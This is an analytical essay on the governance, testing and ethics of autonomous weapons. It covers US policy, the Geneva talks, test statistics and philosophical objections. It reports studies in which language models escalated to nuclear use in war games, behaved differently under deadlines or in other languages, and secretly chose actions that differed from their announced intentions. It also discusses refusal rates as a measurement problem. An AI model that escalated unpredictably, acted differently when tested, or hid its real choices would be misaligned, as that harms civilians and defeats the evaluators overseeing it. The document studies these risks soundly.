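The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is useful because a gun that defends a ship needs a different kind of supervision from a munition that searches farmland. But it also lets officials approve a weapon and then call whatever judgement its operators exercise appropriate.

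The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, and the department's leaders can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The directive also depends on people to apply it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that by February 2026 the department had filled only three of its ten authorised jobs in responsible AI.

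Congress could make the rule harder to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The draft repeats the phrase about human judgement but adds specific requirements. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. In the same draft, however, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

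In its July/August issue, the Arms Control Association described the text as a committee draft. Such a draft has no legal force until both houses of Congress pass the same bill and the president signs it, and either house can change the wording before passing it.

The effect of the requirements for supervision and manual control would depend on how strictly the Pentagon interpreted them. A strict reading would exclude a munition built to hunt for radars under jamming, because nobody can take control of it once the link is gone, and the objector would then be right about that weapon. A looser reading would require only that the munition's controls work when the link does. On either reading, investigators could use the required records to find out which rules a weapon was following when it attacked. But the Pentagon office that would have to check that these systems work in realistic conditions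 faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The draft would bar the Pentagon, without exception, from using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Under the draft, a person would decide whether to launch, but might choose among targets that software had picked.

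### The Geneva talks

A treaty is the only one of these limits that could also bind an enemy, which would reduce the military disadvantage of obeying it. States have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. The convention has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

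At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that they put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons.

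*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 started the week with clear majority support and was then weakened. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", and during the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

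The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, since the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Both assessments are reasonable, because the experts now have a task and a deadline, but any state that dislikes their text in 2028 can still keep it from becoming binding. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to seek one outside the convention. Such a treaty could set stricter rules, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

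A state can leave a treaty after joining it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than compliance with the mine ban, because a state can destroy mines in front of witnesses. Two munitions that look identical can run software with different limits, and an army could show inspectors a version with a 300-metre limit and load another after they left.

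## Testing that the constraint holds and the autonomy remains

Loading new software after the inspectors leave can defeat a test, but a system can also pass an honest test and still be useless, since a munition that never attacks never violates its constraints. Reviewers therefore have to check both that the radar-hunting munition keeps its strikes at least 300 metres from inhabited buildings and that it still finds and attacks radars by itself. These checks require different measurements.

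### Five measures

Reviewers can calculate these measures from test cases in which people already know which attacks the rules permit.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | Forbidden attacks made, divided by the chances to make one |
| Needless refusal rate | Permitted attacks refused, divided by the chances to make one |
| Referral share | Attacks passed to a person, divided by attacks proposed |
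| Size of the permitted set | Actions in *C(s)* divided by actions in *A(s)*, averaged over situations |
| Mission loss | Fall in the mission value *V* compared with the same system without the constraint |

In the earlier example, the constraints left three of the five possible actions, or 60%. The best available value fell from 9 to 6, a mission loss of one third. A human crew would lose as much under the same rules, so mission loss measures how much the rules reduce mission value. Refusals and referrals better indicate how much the machine still does alone.

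In a hypothetical case, four munitions each propose attacks on 1,000 radars. The rules permit 600 of these attacks and forbid the other 400 because those radars are too close to inhabited buildings.

| Munition | Forbidden radars attacked | Permitted radars refused | Attacks referred to a person | Permitted radars attacked without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
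| Refers every attack | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores the rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Applies the rule imperfectly | 0.5% | 5% | 4% | 92% |

A reviewer who looks only at violations will prefer either of the first two munitions to the last one, although neither has any operational autonomy in attacking, while one who looks only at how much the munition does alone will choose the one that ignores the rule. A single accuracy score does not solve this problem, because if 990 of the 1,000 radars stood beside houses, the munition that never attacks would be right 99% of the time.

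Two simple changes to the test help testers detect munitions that only appear autonomous. If testers cut the communications link and repeat the trials, a munition that refers every attack to a human operator stops working. If they move the radars between runs and a munition still strikes the same coordinates, it is following a script rather than choosing targets.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often 31 public language models and three military ones refused legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions outright. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) used a different set of military questions and found a maximum refusal rate of 1.7%, or nine questions. The gap suggests that a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

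Even the low refusal rate may be a problem, because the refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern high-consequence matters such as when a soldier may open fire. If all nine refusals fell among 50 such questions, the model would refuse 18% of them. Reviewers therefore need the refusal rate for each type of case as well as the average.

### How many clean trials

Let *p* be the true violation rate. If trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a violation is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

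(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the munition breaks its rule less than once in 10,000 chances, testers need about 30,000 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 trials.

A munition that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of 30,000 clean trials. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%, so a munition has to be roughly ten times better than the standard to have a good chance of passing.

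Showing that the autonomy remains takes fewer tests than showing that the constraint holds, because armies can tolerate a higher rate of needless refusals than of civilian deaths. Sixty permitted attacks without a refusal are enough to put the refusal rate below 5%. A manufacturer with a small budget could therefore be tempted to test the munition's autonomy thoroughly but barely test the constraint.

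The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. If the munition meets a forbidden radar in one mission out of 20, then 30,000 missions contain 1,500 chances to break the rule, and a clean record supports a bound of 1 in 500 per chance. If the testers build 300 simulated landscapes and fly each one 100 times, and the munition's mistakes depend mainly on the landscape, they have closer to 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 in 100.

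More trials under the same conditions cannot show how the munition behaves under different ones. Suppose 2% of wartime encounters take place in heavy smoke, which the testers left out, and the munition breaks the rule in 1 in 20 of those encounters. Those violations alone produce an overall rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

### Language models in simulated crises

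Researchers can test language models thousands of times at little cost, and some have had them make decisions for simulated countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model played eight nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none escalated in a predictable pattern.

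Rivera and colleagues also varied the instructions. With GPT-3.5, removing the nations' goals significantly reduced violent and nuclear actions, while most other changes made no clear difference. An army cannot restrain a system this way, because the system needs goals to carry out a mission.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked for restraint more directly. They reran the simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. In one version, they told the model to write private notes before acting on how to reduce the risk of escalation. In another, they told it to balance its objectives against unwanted reactions from its adversaries. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

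| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Notes on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 |
| Less randomness in the model's output | 3.33 |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 |

Fifty words of notes on de-escalation cut the score by 57% and reduced nuclear actions from about six across ten simulations to none. That is a real improvement, but zero in ten simulations is still compatible with a 26% chance of nuclear use in each one. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but they concede that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. The notes may therefore have improved the model's decisions or only made it less likely to act.

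In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The games had winners and losers, so they measured both restraint and success. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nobody told the models to avoid nuclear weapons, so the games measured their tendencies rather than their obedience to a constraint.

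GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 appeared restrained and ineffective in tests without deadlines but unrestrained and effective in tests with them, so a reviewer who ran only one set would have missed the change. Payne cautions that the tests with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Either way, the results of one set did not carry over to the other.

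The definition of a violation matters just as much. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances, which include both sides of a game against itself, so it never broke a rule against doing that. It would have broken a rule against any nuclear use in 12 of them, because it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further. Even zero all-out wars in 14 appearances is compatible with a true rate of 19%. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times a random accident built into the game had turned a lesser nuclear action into a greater one, so a reviewer has to decide whether to count the action the model chose or the one that resulted.

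Payne also found that no model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. All eight were permitted, so the number of permitted options overstated the range the models used.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions instead of playing out whole crises. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which were expanded to 9,514 prompts by varying the country and wording. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9%, which a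 reviewer who looked only at the first figure would have missed.

On average, all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, so we learn little about a model by asking once. Asking many times doesn't solve the problem either, because answers within a scenario tend to be similar. Jensen and colleagues sensibly treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. If a model never chose a nuclear option in the 76 scenarios, we could then conclude only that it would choose one in fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios, even if it had given thousands of answers.

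Testers can also easily overlook the effect of language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of English runs and none of the 30 Japanese runs. Switching to French raised Gemini Pro 3.1's rate of launch recommendations in the same situation from 53% to 100%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

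The language Sonnet reasoned in had more effect than the language of the question. When Touchent gave it an English prompt and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction contained nothing about strategy or morality. An allied headquarters that uses a model in several languages would have to test it in each one.

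When victory was certain, holding back did not change the outcome. When launching was the only way to win, reasoning about the Japanese version of the problem still cut Claude Opus 4.6's launch rate from 90% to 43%, and the model lost each time it held back. Most people would call holding back the right choice, but a reviewer who scored only victories would record it as a failure.

Nuclear war is an extreme test, but every model in Drinkall's simulated crises also broke a more ordinary rule, the ban on attacking civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically in military use. The results support this claim for a model that acts alone. None of these studies tested a model with a governor checking its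 proposals, so they do not rule out that arrangement.

### Matching a medic's values

Researchers are also studying whether engineers can set a system's values deliberately and measure the result. DARPA (2022) launched In the Moment, a programme planned to last three and a half years, to develop a numerical score for how closely a machine's decisions match a person's. It started with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first and often disagree.

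The researchers describe each medic by a few attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested four: how strongly the medic tends to favour patients who are not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect themselves, and leave a patient to search for others. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) had used a different list of six, including fairness and risk aversion, and labelled the possible answers to each scenario as showing a high or low level of an attribute.

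Setting an attribute can change whom the system treats first. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured. When the researchers set "moral desert" to high, the system treated the thief second and gave the other person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain one way to score the match. They give medics a series of hard choices and represent each attribute as a probability distribution, because people do not always choose in the same way. If *P* is the medic's distribution, *Q* is the machine's and *M* is the average of the two, the distance between them is

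JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a simplified case with two options, if the medic chooses the patient likelier to survive 80% of the time and the machine does so 20% of the time, the distance is 0.28.

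Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 choices per person for each scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the results statistically, so the profiles are approximate.

McVay and colleagues found that adjusted systems matched people significantly better than unadjusted ones on all four attributes. They then showed 64 military medical staff the decisions of different systems without adjusting for a single "right" answer. In 85% of forced choices, participants preferred to delegate to the adjusted system rather than the unadjusted one. Closer matches also received higher trust ratings, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

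Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried the same methods on its own medics in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the participants reviewed decisions presented as a medic's and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. As of March 2026, Dstl had not yet reported its analysis.

A machine can closely match a person's values even when those values are unacceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated, so a machine that accurately copied a medic who puts their own unit first could break the law while scoring perfectly. It is safer to apply the Convention as a constraint and use the medic's profile only to choose among the options the Convention allows.

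Trust is an even weaker substitute for testing. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions in the second phase, up from 60% in the first. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the second phase began in April 2025, covers cybersecurity and aims at delegation without human supervision. More delegation gives the system more operational autonomy, but it is an improvement only if the system deserves the trust. The research on automation bias found that people also trust machines that are wrong.

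### How hard the test cases are

Reviewers can learn little from a violation rate unless they know how difficult the cases were. Suppose a munition breaks its rule once in 100,000 easy cases, such as a radar in an empty desert, and once in 200 hard ones, such as a radar in a crowded suburb. If 1% of the test cases are hard, the overall rate is about 1 in 17,000. If 30% of the cases in an actual campaign are hard, the same munition's rate is about 1 in 660.

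A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV, is meant to measure this difficulty. Its aim, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, is to create benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a planned use and the readiness of a system to perform in it. The programme develops no weapons or control software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* says the programme is meant to give testers a common language for describing ethically difficult situations. In December 2024 DARPA announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024), which suggests that there was no accepted method to start from.

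One obstacle to testing is the number of possible situations. Peggy Wu, a scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that for a machine doubt is "more like probability", and that the calculation quickly grows very large. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether a building has people in it, produce more than a million combinations, so testers have to choose a sample. With a benchmark of difficulty, they could at least avoid filling it with easy cases.

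Manufacturers can train their systems on a shared benchmark, so a good score might show only that a system was trained on the test cases. To prevent this, reviewers would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

### A question no program can always answer

Some critics think testing must fail because a computer cannot always recognise the right choice. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014) that this limit provably holds even when a right choice exists and all the relevant facts are available.

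In one thought experiment, a robot guards an engineer who has written software for a railway switch. The engineer may have hidden an instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. The robot ought to release the engineer if the software is safe and keep the engineer in custody if it is malicious. The robot has the complete code and unlimited time.

The argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a program *A* could, a programmer could use it to build a program *A′* that takes any program *B* and checks whether *B* stops when given its own code as input. *A′* then runs for ever if *B* would stop, and stops if *B* would not. Given its own code, *A′* would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This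 is a contradiction, so *A* cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues show that a program able to find every hidden instruction could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Any robot guard must therefore, in some cases, give the wrong answer or never answer. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of road convoys and must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious.

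The proof is sound, but it allows a system to fail to answer instead of answering wrongly, which matters if the system is allowed to refuse. A drone could run the convoy's autopilot on one possible input after another, for more and more steps, and attack only after finding an input that makes it carry out the harmful instruction. The drone would never attack a convoy with safe software, and it would eventually identify every malicious one, though perhaps centuries too late. So the constraint can hold in every case, and the theorem limits only how well the drone performs its mission.

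Refusal protects the railway engineer less, because the robot is already holding them, and they stay in custody despite being innocent while it waits for an answer. As with the air defence system that holds its fire, the designer has to decide which mistake the system should risk when it is uncertain.

Most military tasks, unlike the railway example, are also bounded. The theorem concerns programs with inputs of any length, but a munition has fixed memory, a limited flight time and sensors that produce a finite number of different readings. In principle, a table could list the right answer for each. The table would be too large to test completely in practice, but that is an engineering problem rather than a logical barrier. The main difficulty is usually that a munition's sensors do not reveal who is inside a building, which more computing power would not fix.

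The theorem matters more to reviewers, because it means that no tool can tell, for every program, whether a weapon's software will ever break a rule. But a reviewer can require manufacturers to write software that is easy to check and to supply a proof that it follows the rules, as researchers have done for planners that rank their options. A computer can check a finished proof even though no computer could find one in every case. The drawback is that the reviewer will reject some safe software because its makers cannot prove that it is safe.

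Englert and colleagues recommend this themselves, along with tamper-resistant logs and official approval for each type of machine. They concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They would prefer that nobody build autonomous weapons, and they fear that a government could excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable" error. That would be a poor excuse, since nothing in the theorem requires a weapon to fire.

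### Approving a weapon that keeps changing

Test results matter only if someone uses them to decide whether an army may have the weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Wood and Hamilton distinguish this legal review from the review by senior officials under Directive 3000.09 and from the technical tests that establish what a weapon can do. All three draw on much of the same evidence.

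A legal review suits a rifle, which behaves the same way years after approval, but software that learns can change within days. Armies have good reason to retrain it when the enemy adopts new camouflage or starts jamming. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing can take longer than developing the next version, and that even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

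Retraining in effect resets the count of clean trials. At 20 test flights a day, 30,000 flights take more than four years, so a munition retrained every month will never complete them. Testers could run the remaining trials in a realistic simulation. They could also rerun the cases that earlier versions got wrong, which would catch old mistakes that return but not new ones.

Putting the constraint in a separate program can keep some test evidence valid when other software changes. If engineers retrain the software that recognises radars but don't change the program that enforces the area boundary, the evidence about the boundary remains valid as long as the munition's navigation and handling also stay the same. However, the evidence that the munition can tell a hospital from a barracks is no longer valid after the retraining.

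Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice during development if the company wants it. Problems would then be found before engineers had built several more versions on top of them. The proposal should save time, but advisers who help design a weapon may find it hard to judge it impartially, and a company that can decline advice may do so when the advice is most needed. Someone else would still have to make the final decision.

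Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing the demand for meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would still decide which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon would then have to pass rigorous tests showing that it identifies those targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances.

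The essay supports this with two cases of human error. In 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, and one investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In 1999 an American aircraft accurately bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had given it the wrong coordinates. A better weapon might have prevented the first accident but not the second, since it would have hit the same wrong coordinates.

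The 2019 essay concluded that Tomahawk missiles already met the standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that systems using machine learning to find moving targets did not. Computer vision has improved since then, but applying the standard still requires a lot of testing. If human crews misidentify one target in 100 and the weapon misidentifies one in 200, testers need about 4,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to test the crews on the same cases as the weapon, because armies seldom have reliable records of their own mistakes.

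The essay also proposes ending American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield. This would create the incentive for improvement that Simpson and Müller hope for, but it could also encourage manufacturers to build weapons that refuse too often, unless the certificate limited needless refusals as well as violations.

A certificate can be limited to particular uses. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, 2026) shows mathematically that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires almost perfect values and complete confidence in its judgement, but that delegating a specific kind of task can be reasonable even if its values are noticeably wrong, because better accuracy or a wider choice of actions can compensate. For the munition, a certificate could name the types of radar, terrain, weather and jamming in the tests,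 the software version, and the maximum acceptable rates of violation and refusal. The certificate would no longer apply if the commander sent the munition into a city after tests in a desert, or if the army retrained it.

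## Whether obeying the rules is enough

Suppose the radar-hunting munition earns its certificate and never makes an attack that its rules forbid, while still finding and attacking radars by itself. Some philosophers and lawyers would still oppose weapons like it, especially ones that targeted people. They think a decision to kill requires something that following rules can't provide. Defenders of these weapons answer that the realistic alternative is to use soldiers, who sometimes break the rules.

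### Fewer violations than soldiers

Ronald Arkin designed the ethical governor with a comparison to human soldiers in mind. He claims that robots could break the laws of war less often than people do, not that they will be perfect in battle. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for better evidence when a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no rage when comrades die, and it can combine more information before it fires. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

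*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* adds evidence from psychology. Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Psychologists believe that people make almost 95% of their decisions by quick intuition, and the share is probably higher in combat. Intuition is subject to dozens of known biases. People also tend to rely on stereotypes when guessing the intentions of anyone who seems unlike them, as enemy civilians often do.

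Heller applies this to a case that critics often use, in which a soldier meets children playing with realistic toy guns. To spare them, the soldier must see that their mother looks afraid rather than angry, realise that the children are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower the rifle in time. If the soldier has a 99% chance of getting each step right and the errors are independent, he or she gets all four right in 96% of such encounters. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 66%. Heller's soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and the children are fifteen years old.

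There is less evidence about machines. Heller treats recognising a uniform as object recognition, and cites a Chinese system that sorted photos of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people. The system still made about one mistake in 19, on images without smoke, mud or captured uniforms. Image recognition has improved since then, but an enemy has reason to disguise what the system must recognise.

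Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that critics of autonomous weapons need not assume an ideal soldier. They say the law of war developed around flawed people, and a machine that cannot understand what killing means does not fit into it. They also accuse Heller of comparing real people with imagined machines. They want people compared with systems as armies actually use them, and quote an account of officers who could approve up to 80 targets an hour.

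They are right about the comparison, since Heller's claim is about what machines will eventually do. But the officers in their example were approving a machine's suggestions, so the example is evidence about hurried approval, not about weapons that act alone. Arkin's claim remains a forecast until someone tests crews and weapons on the same cases. The following objections are meant to hold even if it comes true.

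### Judgement and rules

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is about what engineers can put into a program:

1. A machine can only follow rules that somebody could in principle write down.
2. No list of rules can capture moral judgement.
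3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.
4. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgement.
5. Therefore it is wrong to leave that decision to a machine.

Premise 2 means that a person with no moral understanding could not get every case right by following instructions, no matter how long they were. The radar truck that is evacuating children from a burning village shows why someone might believe this. A designer can add an exception for vehicles carrying civilians, but the enemy may then put a civilian in every radar truck, and the exception will need another exception. People deal with such cases by noticing which facts matter and imagining what an attack would do to those involved.

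Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly argues that people must make the judgements that the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack "rather than numbers or technical indicators".

The argument's weak point is the word "rules", which changes meaning between the first two premises. A language model's behaviour follows from billions of numbers that somebody could write down, so in one sense it follows rules. But the case for premise 2 is about instructions that a morally ignorant clerk could apply, and those numbers are not such instructions. Nobody has shown that a trained network could never match the judgements of a good officer. Purves and colleagues answer that matching them would not be enough, because real moral judgement also requires abilities, such as moral imagination, that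 they think robots cannot have. With that answer, they give up the claim that the machine must choose wrongly and object instead to how it chooses.

Heller questions how often judgement is needed. A uniform usually settles whether a soldier is a lawful target, and an attack on a submarine may put no civilians at risk. Proportionality does call for judgement, but its standard is so vague that soldiers may not apply it well either. Better constraints can therefore address part of the objection by restricting weapons to places where hard cases are rare. In a crowded city, an army would need either a machine with good judgement or a person to decide.

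The second argument is about motives. Purves and colleagues hold that a killing in war is fully justified only if the killer acts for the right reasons, and that a machine does not act for reasons at all. Even a machine that killed only the people a good soldier would kill would therefore do something morally deficient. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it offers a legal way to kill members of a group he hates. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even if he obeyed every rule and acted just as a soldier with decent motives would. A machine is more like a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills.

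Heller replies that the machine does not decide anything, so the reasons that count belong to the people who programmed and launched it. Purves and colleagues reject this because the weapon's purpose is to tell targets apart and choose between them, as a soldier would. The reply works better for some attacks than for others. A commander who launches the munition against radars has a reason to attack radar crews in that area, but no reason specific to any one crew. Artillery officers who shell a position without knowing who is in it also lack such a specific reason, and few people think this alone makes the shelling wrong.

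A human decision does not guarantee good reasons either. Heller quotes a drone pilot who said that remote combat was "like a video game" and could get "a little bloodthirsty". If motives matter this much, armies would have to examine their soldiers' motives as well as their machines.

No constraint can remove the defect described in the argument from motives, because the defect remains even when every action is correct. A machine with its own reasons could avoid it, and so could a person who decides for good reasons. But Purves and colleagues do not treat the defect as decisive. In a passage that Heller quotes, they accept that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" it. They do not name the smallest reduction that would be enough. Their argument is therefore best read as a moral objection that an army must weigh against the lives a weapon would save.

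### A mistaken order in Khowst

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a real case that may show what judgement adds to obeying the rules. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the fire went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

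Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions but not make them, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses behaviour and context to work out which. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where the surroundings are less ambiguous.

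The shooting is weak support for this conclusion, because the person in charge, Ramos, had good information and elite troops and still got it wrong. Ramos interpreted the reports with human judgement, which included trust in the men who made them. That trust was reasonable, but it gave Ramos no reason to doubt three reports that agreed. Heller could use the same story as an example of how exhaustion and expectation affect soldiers.

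But a machine with the same information might have made the same mistake. A rule requiring two sources to agree would have allowed the attack. So would a governor requiring 90% certainty, if it treated the agreement of all three sources as strong evidence. If the radio messages had led the snipers and gunners to expect an enemy, their reports were not independent, and counting sources would not have revealed that.

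A different rule might have prevented the shooting. Software could block fire near the last known position of friendly troops until someone confirmed where they were. This would need working trackers and a radio link, but no moral insight. Ramos himself says the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions. In this case, a constraint might have prompted the doubt that judgement did not, and it would have applied to a human decision.

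Afterwards, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A rule could not have supplied that. A weapon that records its own firing still cannot admit a mistake or live with the memory of it for seventeen years, as Ramos did. His response did not help the two wounded men, but it matters to anyone who thinks a killing must be somebody's act.

### Discretion fixed in advance

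The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti put the emphasis on when the decision is made. Lieblich presented their argument to government experts in Geneva, as Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, sets out:

1. A state that uses force in a modern war exercises power over individuals, much as a government agency does.
2. Anyone who exercises such power must consider each case as it arises, and must not settle it completely in advance.
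3. A weapon that selects targets without a person settles each case in advance, through its program.
4. Therefore such a weapon must not make the final decision to kill, even if it produces good results.

Premise 1 would have surprised lawyers in the 19th century, who saw war as a contest between whole nations. Lieblich points out that many wars now set a powerful state against an armed group in a territory whose own government cannot protect the people living there. The attacking state has power over those people's lives, so it owes them some of what a government owes its citizens.

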